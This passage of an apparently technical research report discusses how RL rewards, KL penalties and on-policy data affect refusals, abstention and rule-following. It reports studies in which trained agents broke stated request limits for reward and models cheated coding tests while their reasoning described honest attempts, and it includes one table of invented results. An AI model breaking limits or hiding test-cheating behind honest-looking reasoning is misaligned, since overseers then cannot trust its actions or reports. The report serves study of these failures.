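The change in the reward determined whether abstention disappeared or became the most common response. *TruthRL* (2025) also found that abstention fell almost to zero when it earned the same reward as a wrong answer, but that the model kept a useful amount of it when wrong answers earned less. Gao and colleagues warn that the second scheme can produce a model that abstains on every question. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so even a small extra reward for abstaining gives abstentions a positive advantage.

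Average reward can hide this problem. Che and colleagues study rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. If λ is 4.5 and a model answers every question with 50% accuracy, its average reward is −1.75. A model that answers nothing gets 0, so the reward curve rises as the model stops answering. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model in their experiments stopped answering questions that it could still solve.

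An arm that rewards refusals should therefore do so only on prompts labeled harmful, and it should track refusals of harmless prompts throughout training. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) gives a refusal the full utility reward only if the whole request is harmful. If part of the request is legitimate, the reward depends on whether the agent completes that part. Rewarding both refusal of harmful requests and compliance with harmless ones still doesn't guarantee a good balance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gave a set of harmful and harmless requests a fixed 5% weight in RL, with a judge that rewarded refusing or redirecting the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones. Compared with the model before RL, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, but compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%.

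### Pairing tasks that differ only in what is permitted

Harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in topic, difficulty and length as well as in whether the model should comply. A paired design keeps topic, difficulty and length the same. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, used this design to study when RL teaches an agent to break stated rules. In one task, the agent earns more by completing more computing jobs, and the instructions limit how many requests it may send to an external service. The tools keep working after the agent passes the limit.

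Each conflict task meets two conditions.

1. The agent can achieve the basic goal without breaking any rule.
2. The best rule-breaking attempt earns strictly more than the best rule-following attempt.

To check the first condition, Shen runs a rule-following attempt that reaches the goal. To check the second, Shen uses a program to calculate the highest reward available within the rules, or an upper bound on it, and then runs a rule-breaking attempt that earns more. This also strictly defines a profitable violation as an attempt that breaks a rule and earns more than any rule-following attempt could.

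Each task has two versions with the same jobs, tools and scoring. One has a low request limit, and the other has a limit high enough to permit the extra requests. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO, using either the task reward alone or the task reward with a penalty for any violation. Each percentage in this table comes from 48 attempts at 24 tasks, and work is scored from 0 to 1.

| | Starting model | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
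|---|---|---|---|
| Low limit, profitable violations | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Low limit, any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Low limit, average work done | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| High limit, average work done | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The task reward made the model better at the work and more likely to break the limit. The model trained with the penalty used the extra requests when the high limit allowed them, so it had not simply become cautious about sending requests.

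Shen measured rule-breaking, not refusal of harmful requests. In these tasks, the agent could always do useful work within the rules, whereas a model that refuses a wholly harmful request does none of the requested work. The study is good evidence that a task reward can teach a model to ignore explicit limits, but it doesn't show how easily such a reward would weaken refusals.

To adapt the design to refusals, an experimenter could write two versions of the port-scanner request with the same code and tests. In the permitted version, a supplied document shows that the user manages the network, and in the forbidden version, the network belongs to someone else. The experimenter would train one arm on the permitted versions and another on the forbidden ones, then give both the same refusal test. If refusals of harmful requests fall equally in both arms, learning to write this kind of code may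 be enough to cause the drop. A larger drop in the forbidden arm would suggest that rewarding forbidden actions has an additional effect. The experimenter should also record how many groups in each arm contained both refusals and working code, because the model will probably refuse the forbidden versions more often at first.

### Adding conflict in graded shares

Increasing the share of conflict gradually across arms, from zero to a little above the level that the audit found, is more informative than training only on conflict. Rewarding harmful compliance directly can remove refusals, so an arm with only conflict would show what a strong reward can do but not what happened in the original run. Swapping permitted tasks for their forbidden versions adds conflict while keeping the total amount of training and the mix of topics constant. The arm with no conflict measures the loss of refusals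 caused by everything else in training, and the further loss in the other arms measures the effect of the conflict.

Shen used paired tasks to make this comparison, training two models on the same 64 underlying tasks for the same amount of time. On the request-limit task, 18.8% of attempts were profitable violations when conflict tasks made up 25% of training, compared with 81.3% when they made up all of it. But a separate run with 25% conflict tasks continued for 128 updates and reached 97.9%, or 47 of 48 attempts.

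The smaller share had slowed the change without preventing it. The longer run used 2,048 attempts, so about 512 attempts at conflict tasks were enough to produce the change. An experimenter who stopped early could wrongly conclude that a 25% share was fairly safe. Comparing the final models can also mislead. On a second task, where the agent had to stay within a resource allowance, the final profitable violation rates were 83.3% for the 25% share, 50.0% for about 50% and 68.8% for 100%. These runs had different lengths, and the study doesn't measure variation between seeds, so the order of the three results is weak evidence about the effect of the share.

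The share of conflict prompts is also a poor measure of the pressure on the model. With groups of eight attempts, a prompt that the model refuses 90% of the time produces at least one compliant answer in 57% of groups, compared with only 7.7% for a prompt it refuses 99% of the time. A training set in which 5% of prompts are refused 90% of the time therefore produces more groups with a compliant answer than one in which 25% are refused 99% of the time. For each arm, the experimenter should count the groups in which a compliant answer earned more than a refusal, and plot the refusal rate against that count as well as against training steps.

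The relationship between how often training rewards abstention and how often the model abstains may be far from linear. Shi and colleagues trained models with 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% unanswerable problems, on which abstention was rewarded. A 1% share had little effect, so testing only 0% and 1% would have suggested that this kind of training did nothing. A 10% share greatly increased abstention in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed almost no improvement at 10% but abstained about 90% of the time at 30%.

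### How large a penalty has to be

Shen also derives the penalty needed to remove the incentive to break a rule. If V_s is the highest reward available from a violation and V_c is the highest reward available within the rules, the best rule-following attempt comes out ahead only when the penalty λ satisfies

λ > V_s − V_c

If a violating answer earns 0.95 and a non-violating one earns 0.70, a penalty of 0.20 lowers the violating answer's reward to 0.75, which is still the higher of the two, while a penalty of 0.30 lowers it to 0.65. Shen used λ = 1. In a refusal experiment where all compliant answers earn the same reward, the threshold is the reward gap from the audit. At the optimum, a penalty on harmful compliance equal to that gap would leave the refusal rate at its starting value, and a larger penalty would raise it.

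GRPO's rescaling also makes the size of the penalty matter less. Che and colleagues show that when answers are so rare that a group contains at most one, a penalty of any size for a wrong answer has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The experimenter is therefore unlikely to learn much from doubling a penalty that is already above the threshold.

A penalty can reduce harmful actions that don't affect a reward for the final outcome. *RLVP* (2026) tested a penalty for harmful actions, which made them about six times less frequent without clearly changing task success. However, the model had only 4 billion parameters and rarely completed those tasks with or without the penalty, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the penalty would lower a capable agent's task success.

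Adding the penalty later may not undo what the model has already learned. Shen took a model trained on the task reward alone and continued its training with the penalty. The model then broke the request limit in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 of 48 when training continued without the penalty. A model trained with the penalty from the start broke the limit in only 4 of 48 attempts, although on a different set of tasks. If an experimenter corrects the reward partway through a run and refusals don't recover, the original reward may still have caused the loss. The corrected arm should therefore start from the original model.

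Shen's experiments also tested rules that were absent from training. The models trained on resource limits had to publish work with up-to-date test reports and approvals. The starting model completed 67.2% of these tasks without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on task reward alone and 89.1% for the one trained with the penalty. The benefit of the penalty over task reward alone is clear, but with 64 attempts per model, the 14-point fall from the starting model could be due to chance. In a more complicated version of the workflow, the model trained on task reward alone completed 45.3% of tasks without a violation, compared with 42.2% for the starting model. It is therefore uncertain whether a reward that favours breaking one rule also makes a model worse at following others.

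## Varying the strength of the KL penalty

If drift causes the loss of refusals, a stronger KL penalty should preserve them by keeping the model closer to the reference policy. A KL sweep tests this by repeating the same training run at several values of β. The results are easy to misread, because β doesn't set drift directly and two programs can apply very different penalties at the same β.

### Running the sweep

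1. Use training prompts on which the audit found no task-refusal conflict, because a larger β would also weaken any reward pressure against refusing.
2. Train at β = 0 and at values separated by a constant factor, such as 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Published values differ by orders of magnitude, so evenly spaced values would waste most of the runs.
3. Keep the prompts, their order, the learning rate and the number of steps the same in every run. A lower learning rate also reduces drift, so changing it along with β would spoil the comparison.
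4. Train at least three seeds at each value.
5. After training, measure every model's drift from the starting model with the same program. Some training programs don't load the reference policy when β is zero, so their logs contain no drift figure for that arm.
6. Plot the refusal rate against the drift that each run reached, with one point per run, and report the task reward as well.

Plotting refusal against β would hide how far each run drifted, which is what the drift explanation is about. Runs at β = 0.001 and β = 0 may drift almost equally far, while two seeds at the same β may drift different distances.

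The following results are invented. Each row is an average over three seeds, and drift is in nats per response (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

| β | Task accuracy | Drift on task prompts | Drift on harmful prompts | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48% | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| 1 | 49% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 3 | 1.1 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 70% | 7 | 2.8 | 86% |
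| 0.001 | 71% | 11 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 0 | 71% | 12 | 4.9 | 81% |

The arm with β = 1 kept all its refusals but learned almost nothing. An untrained model would also have kept its refusals, whatever causes their loss in a normal run. The experimenter should therefore decide in advance how much task reward an arm must gain before its result counts as evidence about drift.

The arm with β = 0.01 is much more informative. It learned the task nearly as well as the unpenalized arm, drifted less, and had a refusal rate 5 points higher. With three seeds per arm and a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about −2 to 12 points. But in a linear fit to all 12 runs that learned the task, the refusal rate falls by 1 point per nat of drift, with an interval of about 0.5 to 1.5. Fitting a trend across the grid uses the runs better than comparing pairs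 of arms. At 48 GPU-hours each, the 15 runs would take 720 GPU-hours.

This trend fits the drift explanation, but the penalty might have preserved refusals in some other way. If the experimenter saved checkpoints of the β = 0 runs, they can check this by measuring refusals at the point where drift on task prompts was 7 nats. A refusal rate near 86% there would support the drift explanation, because the model would have lost about the same number of refusals at the same drift with or without the penalty. Training with a lower learning rate is another way to reach that drift without the penalty.

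Two other results would count against drift as the explanation. If the arm with β = 0.01 had drifted 7 nats but refused only 81% of the time, reducing drift by 5 nats would not have prevented any of the change in refusals. If the unpenalized checkpoint at 7 nats had refused 91% of the time, drift alone would not explain the 86% in the penalized arm. In both cases, the experimenter needs enough seeds to rule out noise.

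### Where the penalty goes and how the program estimates it

To estimate the KL divergence, a program takes each sampled token and calculates u, its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current model. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares three common estimators:

- K1 = −log u
- K2 = ½(log u)²
- K3 = u − 1 − log u

K1 and K3 give the correct divergence on average, but K2 does not. K3 usually varies less from sample to sample and is never negative, which makes it convenient for measuring drift.

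An estimator that measures KL divergence correctly may still give the wrong gradient for penalizing it, because the gradient depends on whether the estimate is in the reward or the loss. If it is in the reward, the training program treats it as a fixed score for the response. If it is in the loss, the program differentiates it directly but can't differentiate through the sampling step that produced the tokens. GRPO normally puts the K3 estimate in the loss.

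*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) works out the gradients for K1 and K3 in both positions, then trains models with each. A simplified example shows how much the choice of estimator and position can matter for refusals. Suppose a reply depends on a single decision to refuse or comply. The starting model complied with a prompt 10% of the time, and the current model complies 50% of the time. The true divergence is 0.51, and its gradient with respect to the log-odds of complying is 0.55. The fourth column gives the average gradient for each version of the penalty, which is how strongly it pulls the model back towards refusal.

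| Estimator | Position | Average estimate | Average pull towards refusal | Training in Shah and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | 0.51 | 0.55 | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | 0.51 | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | 0.51 | 0.15 | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | 0.51 | 0.40 | Stable |
| K2 | Loss | 0.73 | 0.55 | Not tested |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average at any β, because the gradient of K1 is the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability, which averages zero over the model's own samples. A sweep with this setup would compare unpenalized runs with different amounts of added noise, and an experimenter could easily conclude that limiting drift doesn't protect refusals. Shah and colleagues tried K1 in the loss at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Training was unstable at two of these values for Qwen2.5-7B and at three for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Principled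 RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which studies models that don't write strictly from left to right, reports that the KL estimate became strongly negative with K1 in the loss. A true KL divergence can't be negative, so a strongly negative estimate in a training log is a warning sign.

K3 in the loss does restrain the model, but its gradient is that of the forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), instead of the reverse divergence in the RL objective. The two gradients differ most when refusal has nearly disappeared. If the current model complies 99% of the time, the reverse divergence gives a gradient of 0.07 toward refusal, while K3 in the loss gives an average of 0.89. Almost all of that average comes from the 1% of replies that still refuse, each of which contributes a gradient of about 88. Updates with no refusals among their samples get almost no gradient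 from the penalty. This may partly explain why *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs* found spikes in the gradient with K3.

K1 in the reward is the best default for a sweep. It was the only one of the four setups with an unbiased gradient, and Shah and colleagues found that unbiased setups produced better models, on the training task and other tasks. K2 in the loss gives the correct gradient for each token's own divergence, but it ignores how an early token changes the tokens that follow. This could matter for refusals, which usually depend on the opening words. All of Shah and colleagues' setups are biased when the training responses come from an older version of the model.

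GRPO divides reward differences by the group's standard deviation, which can change the effective strength of the KL penalty. In the port scanner example, the standard deviation was 0.4, so GRPO multiplied the reward differences by 2.5. A penalty in the loss is not rescaled, so the effective β on that prompt is 40% of the value in the configuration file. Putting the penalty in the reward before rescaling causes a different problem. If all five attempts refuse and earn the same task reward, their rewards differ only by tiny differences in the KL estimate, and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into full-sized advantages. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation avoids both problems.

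### Resets of the reference policy

Some training programs replace the reference policy with the current model from time to time. After each reset, the penalty no longer applies to earlier drift, and the logged divergence returns to zero even though the model is just as far from where it started.

Suppose complying with a prompt earns 0.1 more reward than refusing, β is 0.1, and the model starts out refusing 90% of the time. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of complying by e. If the program then resets the reference to the current model and trains to the optimum again, it multiplies the odds by e again. After three such rounds, the refusal rate is 31%, the same as after one round with a third of the original β. The model has then diverged from the starting model by 1.0 nats, but the logged divergence never exceeds 0.12 because it is measured from the most recent reference.

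If the reference is a moving average of the model, as in *EMA Policy Gradient*, the KL penalty also stops counting old drift, but gradually. Keeping the reference frozen is simplest for a KL sweep. If the run under investigation used resets, the experimenter should reproduce them in every arm and measure drift from the original starting model.

### Drift on task prompts and on harmful prompts

The KL penalty doesn't limit drift on harmful prompts that are absent from training, so experimenters should measure drift on those prompts as well as on the training prompts.

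A change in refusals always produces drift on the prompts where it happens. If the refusal rate falls from 90% to 10%, the average divergence on those prompts must be at least 1.76 nats per response, because refusing or complying is part of the output. A correlation between lost refusals and drift on harmful prompts is therefore partly guaranteed, and is only weak support for the drift explanation. Drift on task prompts has no such guaranteed link to refusals, so a correlation there is more informative. A large difference in refusals between two arms with equal drift on harmful prompts is also informative, because it means that one arm's drift came from changes other than lost refusals.

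Averaging the divergence over tokens can make a model that has almost entirely stopped refusing appear to have barely changed. If the 1.76 nats come entirely from the opening words and the average reply has 300 tokens, the divergence is only about 0.006 nats per token. It is better to report the divergence per response and to give a separate figure for the first 10 or 20 tokens.

### How well drift predicts forgetting

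*RL's Razor* provides the main evidence for a link between drift and forgetting. The R² of 0.96 in Lambert's textbook describes only the paper's toy experiment with a small image classifier. The researchers first trained the classifier to tell even digits from odd ones and to recognize items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. They tested several RL and SFT methods, each with 15 learning rates, and got about 500 results per method by including checkpoints from partway through training.

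They also tested whether other measurements of change could predict the loss equally well. This table gives the R² of a quadratic fit for each.

| What the researchers measured | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL divergence on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L1 norm | 0.34 |
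| Weight change, L2 norm weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, L1 norm | 0.52 |
| Change in internal activations, L2 norm | 0.55 |

The best predictor of forgetting was the forward divergence, averaged over the starting model's outputs. The standard KL penalty limits the reverse divergence, averaged over the trained model's outputs. The two predicted forgetting almost equally well, so the difference probably matters little here. The low scores for changes in weights and activations matter more for a refusal study. At least in this toy experiment, the size of the change in weights predicted forgetting much worse than the size of the change in outputs.

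A correlation could still arise because some third factor increases both drift and forgetting. The study's best evidence against this is an experiment in which any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many sets of labels would give perfect accuracy. The researchers calculated the set that required the least divergence from the starting model and used it for SFT. The resulting model forgot even less than the ones trained with RL, although SFT with arbitrary labels caused much more forgetting. This suggests that distance from the starting model mattered more than the training algorithm.

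The evidence from language models is weaker, with an R² of 0.71 for Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use. The researchers attribute the remaining scatter to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy, but other causes could contribute. Their six tests of earlier abilities covered subjects such as general knowledge, common sense and programming, but not refusals of harmful requests.

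The researchers trained these language models without a KL penalty. The models' drift varied because the researchers changed the training method, learning rate and other settings. The toy experiment tested only one penalty coefficient, 0.1, in one GRPO arm. The study therefore supports a relation between drift and forgetting, but it did not test whether a stronger penalty would reduce either.

### What changing the penalty did

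Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with the KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). They trained four models from the Llama and Qwen families on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Removing the penalty had little effect on the tradeoff between learning the new task and losing performance on others, except when they trained Llama models on the instruction-following task, IFEval.

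This result may be compatible with *RL's Razor*, which concerns drift from the starting model rather than the strength of the penalty. A penalty can only prevent forgetting that would have happened without it. GRPO tends to stay close to the starting model anyway, partly because it trains on the model's own responses, so the penalty may have had little drift to prevent. If, for example, imitating another model's answers caused 40 nats of drift, GRPO without a penalty caused 5, and GRPO with a penalty caused 4, drift could explain most of the difference between imitation and GRPO even though changing β had almost no visible effect. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Chen and colleagues published drift figures for GRPO only from runs with the penalty.

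Their results also provide little evidence about refusals in particular. After training on general knowledge, a 10-point fall on one safety test would have changed the average over the five other tasks by only 2 points.

An appendix to the same paper casts doubt on the relation between drift and forgetting. Chen and colleagues estimated the forward divergence on 100 examples from the new task and compared it with the average loss on other tasks. After training on general knowledge, the correlation across models, methods and tasks was only 0.52.

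| Training method | Llama-3.2-1B drift | Llama-3.2-1B loss | Qwen-2.5-1.5B drift | Qwen-2.5-1.5B loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 points | 0.4 | 0.5 points |
| SFT on the starting model's own correct answers | 39.3 | 34.6 points | 3.0 | 14.0 points |
| SFT on a larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 points | 9.2 | 11.9 points |

GRPO had the least drift and caused the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task in the appendix. But in four of the six, the kind of SFT with more drift caused less forgetting than the other kind. Drift therefore distinguished GRPO, which caused very little forgetting, from the two kinds of SFT, which caused a lot, but it didn't reliably show which kind of SFT caused more.

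The figures are also hard to compare across settings. Llama lost 0.3 points with a drift of 4.1, while Qwen lost 14 points with a drift of 3.0. On the arithmetic task, SFT produced drifts of about 800 to 1,250. Pooling such different scales probably lowered the correlation. In a refusal study, it makes sense to fit a separate curve for each starting model and training task, and not to use one model's curve to choose a safe amount of drift for another.

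### Safety at different distances from the starting model

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, plotted a measure of safety against drift. They first used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and one Mistral model to respond safely to harmful prompts. They then fine-tuned these models on grade-school mathematics with various learning rates and numbers of epochs. The safety score, which came from two automated judges of harmful content, fell as the divergence per token increased, and it fell less for larger models.

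Beyond about 0.3 nats per token, the models' helpfulness on harmless prompts also collapsed. Such models have lost their general abilities along with their safety, so their results are little help in explaining refusals. A KL sweep may produce similar models at β = 0 if training becomes unstable, and including them can make a fitted trend look much steeper than it is among working models.

The researchers also compared starting models with different safety training. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), gives extra weight to the worst responses in each group, so that safety depends less on the model staying unchanged. They fine-tuned Mistral models trained with GRPO or FRPO under 48 combinations of settings. At similar distances from their starting points, the FRPO models kept higher safety scores. The loss of safety therefore depended clearly on the starting model,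 not on distance alone.

Most of this evidence comes from SFT, where learning rates and other settings produced the drift. In one experiment, Sabbaghi and colleagues used GRPO to make the models more helpful and tuned β so that all of them drifted about equally far. Safety still differed between the starting models, although the safer ones also tended to be slightly less helpful. Responses became longer during this training, and the answers to harmful prompts became more detailed. More detailed answers can raise a harmfulness score even if the model refuses just as often, so a KL sweep needs a refusal rate as well.

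The value of β in the original safety training can also affect how safe a model remains after later fine-tuning. With FRPO, a smaller β in that stage left models safer, within the range that preserved helpfulness, because the weaker penalty let the method search further from the reference model for a robust solution. If an experiment uses starting models from different developers, differences in their earlier training could therefore be mistaken for effects of the later RL.

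### Other effects of the penalty

In *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute found that a KL penalty can change how a model's reasoning relates to its answer. They trained models on programming problems that were almost too hard to solve but had tests that the models could cheat. The prompt described the ways to cheat and told the models not to use them. The models learned to cheat both with and without the penalty.

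Without the KL penalty, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model usually wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat, and then cheated. With β = 0.02, its reasoning more often described an honest attempt while its code cheated. The result held across three seeds. In a single run with Qwen-2.5-32B, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful in this sense without the penalty, and nearly all of it was unfaithful with the penalty. The penalty made up only about 2% to 3% of the total loss.

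The researchers favour an explanation based on which tokens the reward affects. A model that can cheat without reasoning about it first gets the same reward whatever its reasoning contains, so the reward puts little pressure on the reasoning, and the penalty pulls it back towards what the starting model would have written. The code, however, can't return to its old form without losing reward. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the output and not to the reasoning, the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by roughly half. This fits their explanation but suggests that something else also contributed.

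Another result shows how a KL sweep could mislead. Models with faithful reasoning had about three times the rate of misaligned behaviour on separate tests, and this group included the models trained without a penalty. Someone who compared only the runs with and without the penalty might conclude that limiting drift had made the model better behaved. But when the researchers kept the penalty at the same β and also rewarded faithful reasoning, the higher rate of misalignment returned. The reasoning drifted further in those runs, so drift could still be the cause, but β alone is a poor description of what happened.

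A similar split between reasoning and answer could affect refusals. If RL rewards compliance, a penalized model might keep writing that a request is dangerous, as the starting model did, and then comply. A judge that reads the reasoning could count this as a refusal, and drift averaged over the whole response could look small. The experimenter should score the final answer on its own and measure drift separately for the reasoning and the answer. If the two drift measurements differ a lot, an arm that penalizes only the answer is worth adding.

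The penalty can also favour refusals because they are short. Suppose RL has changed the model's general style by 0.02 nats per token. If the training code sums the penalty over all tokens and subtracts it from the reward, a 500-token answer accumulates 10 nats and a 20-token refusal only 0.4. At β = 0.05, the answer then loses 0.48 more reward than the refusal, which is nearly half the reward for a correct answer. A larger β might therefore increase refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so each arm also needs testing on harmless prompts that look dangerous.

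β can also affect whether training works. Shah and colleagues observed that a penalty can stabilize training when the responses come from outdated versions of the model. If the model trained with β = 0 in such a setup refuses less often, the experimenter should check whether its task reward collapsed or its answers became incoherent before attributing the change to drift.

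## Comparing on-policy with off-policy training data

RL usually damages a model's earlier abilities less than SFT does. A popular explanation is that RL uses on-policy data. If that explanation also applies to refusals, off-policy data could be why some runs lose them. But comparing GRPO with SFT is a poor test of this, because the two methods differ in at least three ways.

- SFT usually imitates another model or a person, while GRPO learns from the current model's attempts.
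- SFT only makes responses more probable, while GRPO also gives failed attempts a negative weight.
- GRPO often has a KL penalty, and SFT normally has none.

### A ladder of arms

Experimenters can separate these differences with a series of arms that changes roughly one thing at a time.

| Arm | Who wrote the responses | Negative weight on failures | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on another model's answers | Another model | No | No |
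| Self-SFT | The starting model | No | No |
| Iterative-SFT | The model at the start of each epoch | No | No |
| SFT on saved RL attempts | A model going through RL | No | No |
| REINFORCE with successes only | The current model | No | No |
| GRPO, β = 0 | The current model | Yes | No |
| GRPO, β above 0 | The current model | Yes | Yes |

The SFT arms use only correct answers. REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm, multiplies the gradient of each sampled response by its reward. If the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, this amounts to SFT on correct answers sampled from the current model.

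Replaying the saved attempts in their original order keeps the data close to what the model would write at each stage, while shuffling them makes the data more off-policy. All arms should use the same prompts. If the other model solves problems that the starting model can't, SFT on the other model's answers will include harder problems than Self-SFT does, so the experimenter should keep only prompts that both models can solve.

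### How strongly each arm pushes against a refusal

When the data are on-policy, the negative weights matter less than they seem to. In the port scanner example, the model complied 20% of the time. If a single number, the log-odds of complying, determines its choice, the gradient with respect to that number is 0.8 for the log-probability of complying and −0.2 for the log-probability of refusing. REINFORCE gives compliant answers a weight of 1 and refusals a weight of 0, so its average gradient is 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.16. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.2 changes the weights to 0.8 and −0.2, but the average gradient is still 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.16.

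Negative weights make on-policy updates less noisy without changing their average direction. GRPO also divides the weights by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how much each prompt contributes to the update.

Off-policy data can make a much larger difference. This table shows the average gradient towards compliance per response, on a training prompt where complying earns a reward of 1 and refusing earns 0.

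| Model's current chance of complying | SFT on a supplied compliant answer | REINFORCE | GRPO, groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

On the prompt that the model almost always refuses, SFT's update toward compliance is on average about 1,000 times as large as REINFORCE's, because REINFORCE can reinforce compliance only when the model happens to comply. Self-SFT also leaves most firm refusals unchanged, because with five samples per prompt, its dataset has only a 0.5% chance of containing a compliant answer to that prompt.

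Mixing a stronger model's solutions into GRPO removes this protection. If one working program from the stronger model replaces a refusal in a group of five refusals, the program gets an advantage of +2 and each remaining refusal gets −0.5.

These calculations apply only to training prompts that the model sometimes refuses. Most of the published experiments instead study how training on one task affects behavior on others.

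### What happened when researchers trained these arms

Chen and colleagues trained two Llama models (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen 2.5 models (1.5 and 7 billion). The training tasks were IFEval (following precise instructions), MMLU (general knowledge) and Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target). The "drop" is the average loss of accuracy on five other tests. For ordinary SFT, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the answers. GRPO updated the model immediately after each batch of attempts, so its data were fully on-policy.

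The table gives the results for the two larger models in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and training | IFEval gain | IFEval drop | MMLU gain | MMLU drop | Countdown gain | Countdown drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 | 7.7 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
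| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 | 2.9 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 11.9 | −0.1 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT gained more than GRPO on IFEval, and learning more may have caused some of its larger drop there. That can't explain the results on Countdown, where GRPO gained more than twice as much as SFT on both models and caused no measurable drop.

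Chen and colleagues conclude from the REINFORCE results that GRPO's advantage estimate isn't what prevents forgetting. The MMLU results support this, but the others are less clear. On Countdown, Llama learned so little with REINFORCE that it may have been unlikely to forget much anyway. On IFEval, REINFORCE gained almost as much as GRPO with Llama but caused a drop more than twice as large. With Qwen, it gained a third as much and still caused a larger drop.

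Self-SFT, which replaces the larger model's answers with the starting model's own, reduced forgetting surprisingly little. Across the two smaller models and three tasks, the average drop was about 21 points with the larger model's answers, 17 with Self-SFT and half a point with GRPO. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in Self-SFT, but the model then didn't learn the task as well, even with ten epochs instead of two.

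Iterative-SFT, which samples new answers at the start of each epoch, worked much better. When Chen and colleagues tested it on the Qwen models with IFEval and MMLU, it matched or exceeded the task accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. SFT on saved GRPO attempts also came close to GRPO, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting. In these experiments, how recently the model had written the answers mattered more than whether it had written them at all.

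### On-policy data and negative examples

Chen and colleagues did not test off-policy training with negative examples. *RL's Razor* did, training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on science questions and separately varying whether the data was on-policy and whether it included negative examples.

| | Failures get a negative weight | Failures have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from the current model | GRPO | REINFORCE with successes only |
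| Responses from other models | SimPO | SFT |

SimPO trains on pairs of responses, making the correct one more probable relative to the incorrect one. GPT-4o wrote the correct responses for SFT and SimPO, and an external model supplied SimPO's incorrect ones. The researchers trained models with many combinations of settings and compared each method's best tradeoffs between learning and forgetting.

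REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT, so on-policy data made a large difference and negative examples made little. However, both off-policy arms used other models' writing, so this experiment alone can't show whether the problem was unfamiliar text or out-of-date text. Self-SFT helps to distinguish the two explanations, because its text is familiar but becomes out of date as training continues.

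### When SFT forgets less than RL

In the toy experiment described earlier, the oracle arm, which used SFT on chosen labels, forgot less than RL did. For each image, the oracle keeps the starting model's relative probabilities for the correct labels and gives wrong labels zero probability. If the starting model gives an image of an even digit a 30% chance of being a 4, a 20% chance of being an 8, and a 50% chance of being odd, the oracle labels it a 4 with 60% probability and an 8 with 40% probability.

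Self-SFT gets its data by sampling from the starting model and discarding wrong answers, which gives the same distribution as the oracle. It is therefore puzzling that training on the oracle distribution caused so little forgetting in the toy experiment while Self-SFT caused so much in language models. One possible reason is that a classifier has only ten labels, while a language model can write a correct answer in very many ways. Five samples per prompt represent that variety poorly, and two epochs of training may make those particular texts far more probable than they were under the starting model. A useful extra arm would use more samples per prompt with the same number of updates.

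In another toy run, the researchers used SFT to train a student on the outputs of a finished RL model. The student matched the RL model on both the new and old tasks, within noise. This suggests that the distribution the model learns matters more than the algorithm used to train it.

### Why RL might find a nearby solution

*RL's Razor* also proves, in a simplified setting, that policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE find the successful policy closest to the starting one. The proof treats training as two alternating steps.

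1. Keep the current policy's successful responses in their existing proportions and discard the rest.
2. Change the weights to fit the resulting distribution as well as possible.

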